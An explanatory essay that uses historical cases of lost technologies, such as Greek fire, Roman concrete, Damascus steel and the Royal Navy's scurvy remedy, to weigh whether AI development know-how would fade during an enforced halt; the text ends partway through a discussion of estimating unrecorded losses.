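# Lost and Suppressed Technologies as Evidence on Whether AI Know-How Could Be Forgotten

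## What it means for a technology to be lost, and why it matters for AI

A lost technology is one that people could once make but that nobody can make now without new research. Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon, is a familiar example. Some researchers propose a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, so that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most intellectual work. How long a halt could last depends partly on whether people would still know how to build AGI after years without trying, and lost technologies offer evidence on that question.

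On one view, a halt would only postpone AGI, because researchers have published the methods of modern AI, students everywhere learn them, and nobody can unlearn them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019): "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied it to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called the idea of stopping "fundamentally untenable", arguing that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation.

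On the other view, abilities vanish when people stop practising them, even if written records survive. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons and called the result "uninvention", because building the weapons again would resemble inventing them again. Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody would carry out large training runs during a halt. The engineers who knew how would move to other work and then retire, their successors would know the subject only from papers, and the equipment would age. Each year a restart would cost more and fewer groups could attempt it, so the halt would need less policing over time, and a long one might sustain itself.

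Part of the disagreement is about politics rather than whether know-how can be forgotten. Amodei also argued that rivals would build whatever one company declined to build, and that nothing could make authoritarian states stop. By September he was calling for a coordinated slowdown, with public support from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). Someone can change their mind about what governments and companies might agree to and still think the formula is simple, and the history of lost technologies bears mostly on the formula.

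### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful statement of the first view in *The Future of Humanity* and names it the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them.

The claim covers only "important basic capabilities." The EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* paraphrases it more loosely, as covering every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. That version is almost certainly false. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while matter and time are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.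 This objection doesn't apply to the narrower wording, because that wording concerns what people can do, by whatever means. For the same reason, a lost recipe is not a counterexample if another method works as well. AGI would remain within reach even if everyone forgot the neural network designs of the 2020s, provided a different design could lead to it.

The conjecture also includes no timeline. Sandberg reads it as denying path dependency (the idea that early choices close off later options) over the whole of history. On this reading, it is compatible with a delay of ten years or five hundred.

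Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. One could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop, so that its condition is not met.

That condition matters when a loss lasts. If a society loses an important capability but people keep working on the problem, the conjecture predicts that somebody will recover the capability or find an equivalent. A loss that lasts for centuries therefore raises the question of whether anyone was still trying. Bostrom makes the same reservation about nuclear weapons when he writes that forgotten knowledge "would be rediscovered once nuclear physics research was resumed", which makes rediscovery depend on the research resuming.

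A halt on AGI is a harder case because it would stop work in one field while the rest of science carried on, so the conjecture's condition would still be met. Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or after general advances have made the direct one so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". If the conjecture is true, a halt confined to AI will eventually end. A permanent halt would have to be an exception of Bostrom's second kind, a technology that people could develop but never do. The alternative is to stop research in general, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would amount to an existential catastrophe.

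Proposals fall between these extremes. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, favours making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms. This would close off more of the indirect routes than limiting large training runs alone.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge can be written down and passed on as text, diagrams or code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and never fully capture in documents. Baking bread takes both. A recipe gives the weights of flour and water and the oven temperature. It may also include the instruction to knead until the dough is elastic, but a beginner doesn't know how elastic dough feels, spoils several loaves finding out, and learns faster beside someone who knows. Bakers would go on baking if every cookbook burned, but if every baker retired, the next generation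 would have to relearn the feel of the dough by trial and error, even with the cookbooks.

A failed attempt at baking bread takes an afternoon, but a failed attempt at building a rocket engine can take months. *Technically Lost*, an essay that surveys vanished inventions, describes the F-1 engines of the Saturn V moon rocket. All the design documents survive, yet NASA engineers still had to re-engineer the engine almost entirely in 2013. Workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody recorded. Knowledge of those quirks is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, but its loss was not the only problem. The original designers had never fully understood the engine's behaviour, and had reached a working version by building, testing and altering it. Suppliers had also stopped making many of the standard parts. The F-1 is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge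 than it first appears, and better evidence that a complete set of drawings may not be enough to rebuild a technology.

### Kinds of loss, and rebuild time

Whether a technology has been lost depends on how we define technology. Bostrom defines it as any useful information that a culture can pass on, including sorting algorithms. By that definition, a technology survives as long as a readable copy does. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on mapping the history of invention adds that the knowledge must be "implemented in some kind of physical substrate", and stresses that nearly every invention depends on earlier ones. By this second definition, a society can lose a technology while keeping a readable copy, if a tool or material it depends on is no longer available.

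Several conditions often pass under the one word "lost":

| Condition | Who can make it now | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | Those who already could | Knowledge, skill and equipment | Blinding laser weapons, whose use in war a 1995 protocol prohibits |
| Secret | Insiders only | Everything, behind a barrier | A laser method of separating isotopes, under US secrecy rules |
| Dormant | Nobody does, though a capable group could | Records or a working understanding | The traction trebuchet, a siege engine that enthusiasts have rebuilt |
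| Lost in practice | Nobody, without new research | Records or specimens, without the skill | The F-1 engine before its re-engineering |
| Lost from all record | Nobody | At most unexplained remains | Medieval Middle Eastern tin-plate printing, until scholars rediscovered that it had existed |

A suppressed technology, one whose use or spread an authority deliberately restricts, can fall in any of these rows. In the last row, nobody can count the inventions that left no trace, so every survey of lost technologies misses an unknown number of the most complete losses.

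An AI halt would begin in the first row, since on its first day everybody who could train a large model still could. Neglect alone would be enough to move it to the third or fourth row. To reach the fifth, every textbook, paper and hard drive that describes the methods would have to disappear, and no halt in a functioning civilisation would come close to that.

Most of the uncertainty therefore concerns the border between dormant and lost in practice, which is a matter of degree. *Technically Lost* calls a technology "senescent" if production could restart trivially and "withered" if the theory survives but restarting would require a long effort to rebuild skills or factories. The essay describes the decline as strikingly fast in some cases, taking barely more than a decade once production lines close.

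We can measure this by rebuild time, the time a capable group needs to regain a lost or dormant ability once it tries. Suppose that AGI is D years of work away when a halt begins, that the halt lasts T years, and that developers then need R years to get back to where they were. AGI arrives after T + R + D years instead of D, a delay of T + R. If nothing fades, R is zero and the halt delays AGI only by its own length, as the first view holds. If a twenty-year halt leaves a rebuild time of five years, it delays AGI by twenty-five years.

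The sum is too simple in at least two ways. D may shrink during the halt if computers become cheaper or researchers in a related field discover something useful. Also, people rebuilding a technology know that it is possible, which the first inventors did not. *Technically Lost* mentions that the American Ivy Mike test of 1952 encouraged the Soviet hydrogen bomb project for this reason. R is therefore likely to be shorter than the original period of invention, often much shorter.

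Rebuild time matters during a halt as well as after it. A group that breaks the rules has to avoid detection for R + D years, or for as much of that time as it works in one place, and the longer the work takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it. R also varies between groups. A large state with money and a chip industry could need two years to rebuild, while a small clandestine team could need twenty.

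### How developers make a deep learning system

Today's leading AI systems use deep learning, a method based on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation. A computer takes numbers that stand for, say, the words of a sentence, then multiplies and adds them in stages, using billions of other numbers called weights. The resulting numbers represent a prediction. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first.

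Training makes them useful. The developers collect a very large stock of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program takes a passage, predicts the next token, compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and expresses the error as a single number. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program adjusts each weight by a simple rule,

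new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

and moves on to the next batch of text. After trillions of tokens the predictions are good, and to predict text well the network has had to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In a second phase developers train the network on examples of good answers and let it attempt tasks that people or programs score, adjusting the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

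The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. Engineers count the individual operations in FLOP, and a common rule of thumb for the first phase of training is six FLOP per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One good AI chip of the mid-2020s, sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 500 years. Ten thousand chips would take under three weeks, provided somebody can keep them working together.

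Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it, which takes far less computing power than training did.

### The layers of AI know-how

"Knowing how to build AI" covers at least six different things, and they need not disappear together.

The basic ideas are the most durable, and they fit in a textbook: neural networks, the rule for adjusting them, next-token prediction, and the discovery that larger networks with more data and compute work better. Amodei's "incredibly simple" formula describes this layer and is hard to dispute at this level.

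Code and training recipes turn the ideas into a working system. A recipe specifies the size and shape of the network, the step size and how it changes over the run, the mixture of data and much else. All of this is explicit, and code is easy to copy. Sandberg recalls that the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but that the export controls largely failed because algorithms and code were so portable. However, code needs upkeep, because programs depend on other programs and on particular chips. Companies also keep many of their best recipes to themselves, and those recipes can be lost if the few firms that have them disappear.

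Large training runs also take practical skill. Among ten thousand chips, some fail every day. The error may suddenly jump in the third week, and an engineer has to decide whether to wait, reduce the step size or go back to an earlier copy of the weights. A wrong guess can waste a great deal of money. People learn this skill by doing it, and few organisations do. It is the closest thing in AI to a baker's feel for dough. *Technically Lost* associates temporary loss in modern industry with secrecy, designs that engineers reached by trial and error without a full theory, reliance on tacit knowledge or custom-made parts, and a period of abandonment. Frontier training already meets the first three conditions to some extent, and a halt would add the fourth.

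Data is easy to copy but also easy to neglect. *Technically Lost* estimates that perhaps two-thirds of links to websites have gone dead over the last decade or so. Text that nobody archived is gone for good, though a later AI developer needs a large and varied collection of text, not necessarily the same one.

Trained weights differ from other kinds of know-how because they can be copied perfectly and used by someone who has no idea how to train a model. A copy lasts as long as the disk that holds it. Anyone can download open-weight models, so nobody knows how many copies exist, and recalling them all is practically impossible. Weights preserve the level of ability their makers reached, but they contain no readable account of how to make a better model. A capable model can still explain methods and write code, so a surviving copy also preserves some of the explicit knowledge in the other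 layers of know-how.

Chip manufacture is the layer of AI that needs the most infrastructure, including factories, purified materials, precision machines and thousands of people whose experience isn't recorded in any manual. Sandberg's review of past bans found that they tend to work where the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, and to fail against "lightweight" technology that people can develop cheaply and out of sight. AI combines lightweight ideas with chips that require heavy infrastructure. Amodei also relies on this need for chips. He calls a general stop untenable, but proposes to slow authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and the equipment to make them.

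The layers also depend on each other, so losing more than one can lengthen the rebuild. A group that has lost only its code can rewrite it while its chips are still available. But if it has lost both its chip supply and its engineers, it must restore the chips first, because people relearn how to do large training runs only by doing them. Most of the time needed to rebuild that expertise is therefore added to the time needed to restore the chips.

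## Case histories of ancient technologies, and surveys of what has been lost

Greek fire, Roman concrete and Damascus steel appear on almost every list of lost technologies. They went out of use for different reasons, and each left something behind, such as texts, buildings or finished blades. They therefore show which parts of a technology are most easily lost and how much the surviving parts help someone trying to recover it.

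### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships through a metal tube called a siphon. In his early ninth-century chronicle, the monk Theophanes the Confessor credited it to Kallinikos, an architect who fled to Constantinople from Syria in about 672. The navy used it to burn Arab fleets besieging the city, and later against rebels and raiders from Rus. Theophanes also mentions ships with siphons shortly before Kallinikos arrived. In Open Forum's *The mystery of Greek fire*, Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides infer that Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon.

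Emperors guarded the liquid fire closely. In a tenth-century manual on statecraft, Constantine VII told his son that when foreigners asked for it, as they often had, he should say that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor, on condition that only Christians make it and only in their capital. Constantine also in effect admitted that a sample had leaked, writing that a governor once took a bribe to hand some over and that fire from heaven consumed him as he was about to enter a church.

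A leaked sample of the fuel did limited harm because the fuel was only part of the weapon. HistoryNet identifies two secrets, the mixture and the means of projecting it. *Secrecy, technology, and war* (Roland 2017, first published in 1992) treats Greek fire as a system made up of the fuel, the ships, the apparatus that prepared the liquid, the siphon, and specially trained crews. On Roland's account, the state divided this knowledge so that each group of technicians or operators knew one component. A prisoner could betray only his own part, and an enemy who captured a ship got the hardware without the people who made the fuel.

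This arrangement was tested in 812, when the Bulgarians took the Black Sea port of Mesembria and found 36 siphons and a quantity of the liquid. The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov has cautiously argued that they learned the secret there. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*. They accept that the Bulgarians captured everything needed to use the weapon, but doubt that they could operate it. An operator had to know how hot the liquid should be and when to open the valve, and neither is obvious from looking at a siphon. The Bulgarians could have recognised the liquid's main ingredients by inspecting it, but not the proportions. Even a cooperative prisoner would probably have been a sailor who didn't know how to make the liquid, since the port held ready-made supplies and there is no sign that anyone there could produce more.

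Their best evidence is that the Bulgarians' first possible use of Greek fire came between 174 and 203 years after Mesembria, and even then the text mentions only torches, resin and an unidentified fire-throwing device. But the Bulgarians had no navy in 812, and the siphons were ship's equipment, probably too cumbersome for use on land. The Bulgarians may have left the weapon alone because they had little need for it, in which case Mesembria is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it seems.

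The Arabs are a better test because they had fleets, petroleum, the foremost chemists of the age and every reason to want the weapon. They captured at least one fireship intact in 827, and an officer from Sicily named Euphemios allegedly gave them the secret soon afterwards. They made petroleum incendiaries, which they threw in pots or shot from catapults, but most historians think they never copied the siphon. However, a ninth-century Latin manuscript, now in Wolfenbüttel, describes a furnace, a copper vessel and a bronze squirting tube on board ship, and attributes them to the Saracens. Either the writer confused the two sides or the Arabs got further than the Byzantines admitted. Kokoszko and Leszka allow for the second possibility but argue that the Arabs would still have been far worse at using the weapon, which would mean they copied the idea, and perhaps the fuel, without acquiring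 the skill.

Nobody recorded when Greek fire fell out of use. The princess Anna Komnene describes its use against a fleet from Pisa in 1099 and against the Normans on land in 1108, and Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides conclude that its use continued until at least the 1180s. No witness reported its use when the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203 and 1204. Later reports are hard to interpret, because crusaders called every incendiary weapon "Greek fire", including those that Muslim armies used against them in the thirteenth century.

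Historians offer several explanations for the silence. The small circle that knew the formula may have died out during the empire's political troubles, which is the danger of dividing a secret in the way Roland describes. The oil came from natural seeps near the Black Sea, and the empire was losing access to the regions that supplied it. The fleet had shrunk in the two decades before the crusaders came. The weapon had also become less valuable, because it had a short range and needed calm weather, and enemies had learned to keep their distance and cover their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar.

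These explanations can all be true. Kokoszko and Leszka link two of them when they suggest that the Byzantines may have forgotten the secret because the ingredients had become scarce. Crews can't practise without fuel, and technicians don't train apprentices when nobody orders their work. On that reading, the Byzantines lost the knowledge only after the supplies and ships had gone, and because they had kept it secret, nobody outside the empire could preserve it.

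Modern scholars have worked out a good deal about Greek fire without having the formula. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that the fuel was petroleum-based and had nothing to do with gunpowder, although earlier chemists had suspected a link. Scholars disagree more about how the Byzantines delivered it. The Greek historian Theodoros Korres holds that they hurled containers of it from a throwing machine, while Haldon argues that they used a siphon. He and Maurice Byrne proposed a design for the siphon in 1977, and in 2002 he helped build a full-size version for a television programme. The builders had to change the layout because even modern welding could not make a crucial part of the 1977 design safe. The finished machine used materials and techniques that the Byzantines had, and it threw a flame of over 1,000 °C about 15 metres.

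Despite that difficulty, Byzantine writers record no accidents with the weapon. Either the crews were extremely well trained, as Kokoszko and Leszka suggest, or the real machine worked differently. The idea that the crew heated the liquid over a furnace rests on only two texts, the Wolfenbüttel manuscript and a Norse saga. So the trial produced an equivalent of Greek fire and showed that the Byzantines could have built a similar machine, but it couldn't show that they did.

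A small team built the 2002 machine for a television programme, about eight centuries after the last good records. For most of that time nobody with money and a workshop was trying to rebuild it, and twentieth-century states that wanted to spray burning oil developed flamethrowers instead. The length of a gap in the record is therefore a poor guide to how long rebuilding will take.

### Roman concrete

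The Roman architect Vitruvius openly described how to make concrete in a treatise on building in the first century BC, and medieval scribes went on copying the treatise. He explains how to burn limestone into lime, how to slake the lime (soak it in water until it becomes a paste), and how much sand to add, which is three parts of pit sand or two parts of river sand to one of lime. He also describes a volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples, now called pozzolana, which makes a mortar that hardens under water. We now know that silica and alumina in the ash react with the lime to form a binding mineral. Vitruvius attributed the effect to the balance of fire, air and water in the ingredients, but Roman builders could make lasting harbours without knowing the chemistry.

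After the western empire collapsed, builders in the west stopped casting huge concrete vaults and harbour piers. No medieval builder attempted anything like the dome of the Pantheon in Rome, which is still the largest unreinforced concrete dome in the world. But masons never stopped making lime mortar. They filled the cores of cathedral walls with rubble and mortar, and Byzantine builders made a water-resistant mortar with crushed brick in place of volcanic ash. The large-scale practice ended, along with the state that ordered such buildings and the trade that shipped the ash around the Mediterranean. The need for underwater mortar returned in the 1750s, when the engineer John Smeaton was building a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks off Plymouth. He imported pozzolana, a volcanic ash, from Italy and found by experiment that limestone containing clay makes a lime that sets in water. Portland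 cement, the basis of modern concrete, was patented in 1824.

Despite that history, Roman concrete doesn't quite count as a dormant technology with a good written record, because the record seems to have been wrong about an important step. Roman concrete contains white lumps of lime a few millimetres across, which many researchers had attributed to careless mixing. Linda Seymour, Admir Masic and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, examined these lumps in samples from the city wall of Privernum, south-east of Rome, using an electron microscope to map the samples' chemistry and X-rays and lasers to identify the minerals. They concluded that the lumps had formed at high temperature. This would happen if the builders had mixed quicklime (lime not yet combined with water) with the ash before adding water. The process is called hot mixing because quicklime gives off intense heat when it reacts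 with water.

They also proposed that the lumps help the concrete to repair itself. A crack tends to run through the brittle lumps, rainwater dissolves some of their calcium, and the calcium then forms new mineral further along the crack, which seals it. To test this, they made concrete with and without quicklime, broke the samples, set the halves about half a millimetre apart and ran water through them. The cracks in the samples with quicklime closed within about two weeks, while water kept flowing through the others.

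This was good evidence that hot mixing can produce self-repairing concrete, but weaker evidence that the Romans usually worked that way, because badly slaked lime can also leave lumps. Stronger evidence came from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 interrupted builders at work and buried their site. In *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (2025), Ellie Vaserman, Masic and colleagues studied the site's heaps of raw material and its walls, which were at different stages of completion. In a dry heap they found fragments of quicklime already mixed with volcanic ash, ready for water to be added. They also distinguished hot-mixed lime from lime slaked beforehand by measuring carbon and oxygen isotopes, which record how lime hardened as it took up carbon dioxide. The mortar in the walls was consistent with hot mixing.

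Vitruvius told his readers to slake the lime before mixing it. He may have been describing a different use of lime, or later readers may have misunderstood him, since he mentions heat. Either way, a builder who followed the standard reading of the best surviving text would have made a different material. Workers on the site knew what to do and probably saw no reason to write it down.

Calling Roman concrete "lost" still overstates what happened. Builders stopped working on that scale because they lacked customers and volcanic ash, but the text survived, and so did the material itself, in thousands of ruins. Scholarly accounts of Roman building came to leave out hot mixing, yet masons in parts of Britain were still mixing quicklime straight into their mortar in the twentieth century. The common comparison between crumbling modern concrete and the Pantheon is also unfair, because we see only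 the Roman buildings that lasted, and because much modern concrete fails when the steel bars inside it rust, a problem the Romans did not have.

AI papers, like Vitruvius's treatise, describe a procedure as the author understood it and may leave out a step that everyone doing the work takes for granted. Seymour and colleagues recovered the step missing from Vitruvius by examining Roman concrete. Future developers could similarly examine surviving model weights and code, though weights contain much less evidence of how a model was made than a lump of lime does of how concrete was made.

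### Recipes that stopped working

Damascus steel shows that a technology can fail while its makers are still at work. Smiths forged the blades, known for their wavy surface pattern, from small cakes of high-carbon steel that Indian producers melted in sealed crucibles. Production declined in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the craft had ended by the early twentieth.

The metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray spent years trying to reproduce the pattern of Damascus steel, and succeeded in the 1990s. They attribute it to traces of vanadium and similar elements in the ore, which make up well under 0.1% of the steel. As the metal solidifies, these impurities settle in thin layers. During repeated heating and hammering, hard particles of iron carbide collect along the layers and form the visible bands. Only some ores contained the right impurities, so if the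 mines ran out or merchants changed supplier, a smith could do everything as his father had done and get a plain blade. He could not have detected vanadium, which chemists identified only in the nineteenth century, and after enough failures he would have had no working method to teach an apprentice.

A change in the ore is a good explanation of how the craft could have died. The remade blades support the metallurgy behind this explanation but do not prove that the ore changed. Broken trade routes, secretive workshops, British policy in India and competition from cheap industrial steel are also plausible causes. *Technically Lost* lists the steel as still not reliably reproducible, partly because the original ores are exhausted. That is hard to reconcile with Verhoeven and Pendray's results, unless "reliably" means routine production.

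The Royal Navy's remedy for scurvy is more troubling, because published, officially adopted knowledge failed in a wealthy and literate state. Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sick men and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly. Lind published the result in 1753. The Admiralty began to issue lemon juice in 1795, the practice was general by 1799, and scurvy nearly disappeared from the fleet.

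Nobody knew why the juice worked. Lind blamed scurvy largely on damp air, and recommended boiling the juice down to a concentrate, which destroyed most of the vitamin C. Many doctors later assumed that the acid was responsible. Limes are more acidic than lemons, so the navy had no reason to expect trouble when it changed from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes in about 1860. But limes contain much less vitamin C, and storage and contact with copper equipment destroyed some of that. Steamships had by then shortened voyages enough that few crews depended on the juice, so the change had no visible effect.

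The weakness came to light in the Arctic in 1875–76, when scurvy crippled the sledge parties of a British naval expedition even though its ships carried lime juice. An inquiry blamed the commander for not sending the juice out with the sledges, but many doctors came to doubt that citrus prevented scurvy at all. By 1900 a popular theory was that bacterial poison in badly preserved meat caused the disease. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition therefore inspected its tins carefully, but its men still got scurvy.

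The recovery of this knowledge began by accident in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, gave guinea pigs scurvy while trying to produce a different disease. Guinea pigs are among the few animals that, like people, cannot make their own vitamin C, so researchers could now test foods against scurvy in weeks. In 1918 Harriette Chick's group in London used this test to show that lime juice was far weaker than lemon juice. Holst and Frølich's result came a little under fifty years after the switch from lemons to limes, and Lind's book was in libraries the whole time.

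The sailors' remedy was lost even though there was no collapse or secrecy and people cared a great deal about the problem. They had an instruction but no correct explanation of why it worked, and it failed when someone changed one of the conditions it depended on. *Technically Lost* describes similar trouble in modern industry. The manufacturer of ritonavir, an HIV drug, suddenly found that the drug would only crystallise in a new form, because microscopic seed crystals of that form had contaminated the production plants. With the same recipe and the same chemists, the company could no longer make the original product in those plants, and it got round the problem with a refrigerated capsule.

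Deep learning also relies on many instructions of this kind. Engineers often choose a step size or an order of training data because it worked last time, with only a rough theory of why. After a long halt, a group with different chips and new software might follow an old recipe exactly and get a worse model. However, it would find out much sooner than the Admiralty did, because developers can see a model's error throughout training and can try a change on a small model in hours. The navy had no easy test until the guinea pig experiments. The comparison is most worrying for problems that appear only in the largest runs, where each test is very expensive.

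### What the surveys count

Single cases don't show how common loss is, so several writers have tried to survey lost technologies more broadly. In 2011 the technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed on American public radio that no kind of technology had ever "gone globally extinct". His book *What Technology Wants* supports this with old techniques that survive somewhere, such as oxcarts in Burma, hand spinning in Bolivia, and those that the Amish and collectors of vinyl records still use. According to *Technically Lost*, people tried to prove him wrong by proposing eight-track tape players, radium suppositories and the corvus, a boarding bridge on Roman warships, but found that each still existed in some form.

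Kelly's test is easy to pass, because a technology counts as surviving if one enthusiast makes it, even if that person rebuilt it from a picture after a gap of two thousand years. This is reasonable for a boarding bridge, which is a plank with a spike. The test is less reassuring for a technology that needs a factory, since no hobbyist keeps chip manufacturing going. Kelly's examples also show continued practice somewhere, often by people who need the technology. A worldwide halt, by contrast, would aim to end large training runs everywhere.

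Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who created an online "tech tree" of historical inventions, reaches a milder version of Kelly's conclusion. He went through nearly all the usual examples and sorted them by how they are supposed to have vanished. Many were never lost technologies. Archimedes' heat ray and the flexible glass of Tiberius's reign are legends. Stradivari's violins involve no lost secret, since listeners in tests can't tell them from other fine violins. Silphium, which the Romans are said to have eaten to extinction, was a plant rather than a technology. The remaining cases are mostly secrets of single inventors or of armed forces, plus a few materials whose exact process nobody wrote down.

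Fortier-Dubois argues that people document important technologies or can work them out from surviving examples, so only those that nobody cares about disappear for good. No modern navy needs Greek fire, because napalm exists. The argument works well for obsolete technologies. It is somewhat circular as a general law, though, because we judge how much people cared partly by whether they kept the technology going. Naval surgeons also certainly cared about scurvy, yet the cure was lost for a time. If he is right, AI know-how would probably survive a halt, because demand for AGI would persist. He makes an exception for small isolated societies, such as the Tasmanians, who are said to have lost several hunting and fishing skills.

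Matthijs Maas's *Technically Lost* treats survival more as a matter of degree. It distinguishes between losing the objects, the memory that they existed, their design, the understanding of what they were for, and the capacity to produce them. Maas then ranks cases by depth of loss. Near the shallow end are obsolete devices that someone still makes. Further down are "prodigal" technologies, which societies lost and later recovered, and then "obsolete enigmas", whose exact workings remain unknown although something else now does the same job. Below those are technologies that depended on an exhausted resource, and genuine losses that nobody has equalled. At the bottom is "dark matter", his term for technologies that nobody remembers, for which he gives no example.

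Examples for the upper grades are easy to find. Maas's prodigal list includes Mesoamerican rubber and the urban sanitation of the Indus Valley, which he says no one matched for 2,500 years. His final list of genuine losses has one entry, the Electronium, a mid-twentieth-century machine that composed and played electronic music. Elsewhere he gives another example, Girolamo Segato's early nineteenth-century method of turning corpses to a stone-like material. Segato destroyed his notes, though his specimens are still in Florence. But anatomists have preserved bodies since the 1970s by replacing their water and fat with plastic, so even this case could move up a grade. Damascus steel and Roman concrete each appear under two headings. The categories are sound, but where a case belongs depends on how closely a modern version must match the original.

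Beatrice Heuser, a historian of strategy whom *Technically Lost* quotes at length, states the opposing view most strongly. She holds that until the late eighteenth century people repeatedly forgot technical inventions and rediscovered them centuries later. The ancient Greeks had the crossbow, but Byzantines in the twelfth century thought it was a new barbarian weapon. Some of her examples are from well after the period she describes. Inventors produced submarines in 1776, 1797 and 1879, and hand grenades with percussion fuses in 1861 and again in 1905. The French army used balloons for reconnaissance in the 1790s, but armies then neglected them until the mid-nineteenth century.

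The later entries are doubtful examples of forgetting. Civilians flew balloons throughout the period when armies ignored them, and a Confederate submarine sank a Union warship in 1864, in the middle of one of the supposed gaps. Armies had stopped using these devices or had never adopted them, but the knowledge remained available. Maas also corrects one of the earlier entries, in which Heuser says the Romans used the trebuchet and western Europe then forgot it. The Roman machines that may have gone out of use were a different type, powered by twisted cords. Heuser's list is better evidence that institutions drop useful inventions than that societies lose the ability to make them.

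Put side by side, the better-documented cases look like this:

| Technology | Main cause of loss | Time until recovery or an equivalent | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Divided secrecy, with a shrinking fleet and oil supply | About 700 years to modern flamethrowers, 800 to a working reconstruction | Chronicles, military manuals and ships' inventories |
| Roman concrete | End of large state projects and of the ash trade | About 1,300 years to Smeaton's water-resistant limes | Vitruvius's text, the buildings, ordinary lime mortar |
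| Wheeled transport in much of the Middle East | Disuse; pack camels were cheaper | About 1,400 years | Wheels in neighbouring regions |
| Damascus steel | Disputed; perhaps a change of ore | About a century to remade blades; industrial steel had already replaced it | Blades and travellers' reports |
| Navy scurvy remedy | A weaker substitute, and no correct theory | About 50 years | Lind's book, naval records, the habit of issuing juice |
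| Segato's preserved bodies | The inventor destroyed his notes | About 140 years to a different method | Specimens |
| McDonald's special sauce | The company changed a secret recipe in 1991 and lost track of the original | 13 years | A supplier who had worked on it |
| Polaroid instant film | Production ended in 2008 | About two years to a first substitute | Machines and former employees |

Each gap in the third column combines the time when no capable group seriously tried to recover the technology with the time it took to rebuild it. The first period makes up nearly all of the gap for Greek fire and Roman concrete, and most of McDonald's thirteen years. McDonald's apparently did not want the old sauce back until 2004, when a supplier helped to reconstruct it. For Polaroid film the first period was close to zero, because enthusiasts and former staff bought machinery from a closing factory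 and started at once. They still needed about two years, and their early film was markedly worse than the original because suppliers had stopped making some of the chemicals.

The thousand-year gaps that people cite therefore don't indicate how long AI could stay forgotten. They show that a technology can stay unused for a very long time when nobody tries to revive it. A halt would have to use law to keep people from trying, despite strong demand, and the ancient cases provide no evidence on whether a law could do that. They also provide little evidence about R, because the people who finally recovered these technologies had far better science than the people who lost them. Bostrom's completion conjecture predicts this pattern, in which general progress eventually makes a neglected technology easy to recover.

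The scurvy case fits the conjecture less well. Capable people worked on the problem for much of those fifty years, so R was long, perhaps thirty years counting from the Arctic expedition. Even here, general progress in laboratory medicine ended the loss. The rebuild was slow because a mistaken theory led researchers to look for the cause in tainted meat, and someone restarting AI research from a few misleading papers could go wrong in the same way.

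### Losses that leave no trace

All these surveys find few complete losses, but they may have missed many, because a survey can only include a lost technology that left an object, a picture or a mention. If past societies completely lost L technologies and a fraction t of them left some trace, a perfect survey would find t × L. Ten entries could therefore mean ten losses with t = 1, or a thousand losses with t = 0.01.

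In a companion essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas illustrates the problem with towers that the Kushan empire built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were wooden with metal tops, stood perhaps 120 to 210 metres high and were far taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire until they were gone. The historian Benjamin Breen calls the resulting distortion the "wooden stupa effect", and describes the historical record as the "fire-resistant remnants of something immeasurably bigger than we can easily imagine." We know about these towers only because people wrote about them, so a comparable structure in a society without writing would have disappeared from history.

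*Technically Lost* cites an estimate that 98 or 99 per cent of ancient Greek and Roman literature is gone, which shows how little of the ancient record can survive. Scholars can attempt such a figure because surviving works mention many books that no longer exist. Craftsmen rarely left such references, and a dyer's trick or a way of joining timber could be lost when a family died out, without anyone else noticing.

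Ecologists have a partial remedy for a similar difficulty. They never see every species in a forest, but they can estimate how many they missed from how many they saw only once. If f₁ species turned up exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the statistician Anne Chao's formula gives a minimum for the number unseen:

unseen ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

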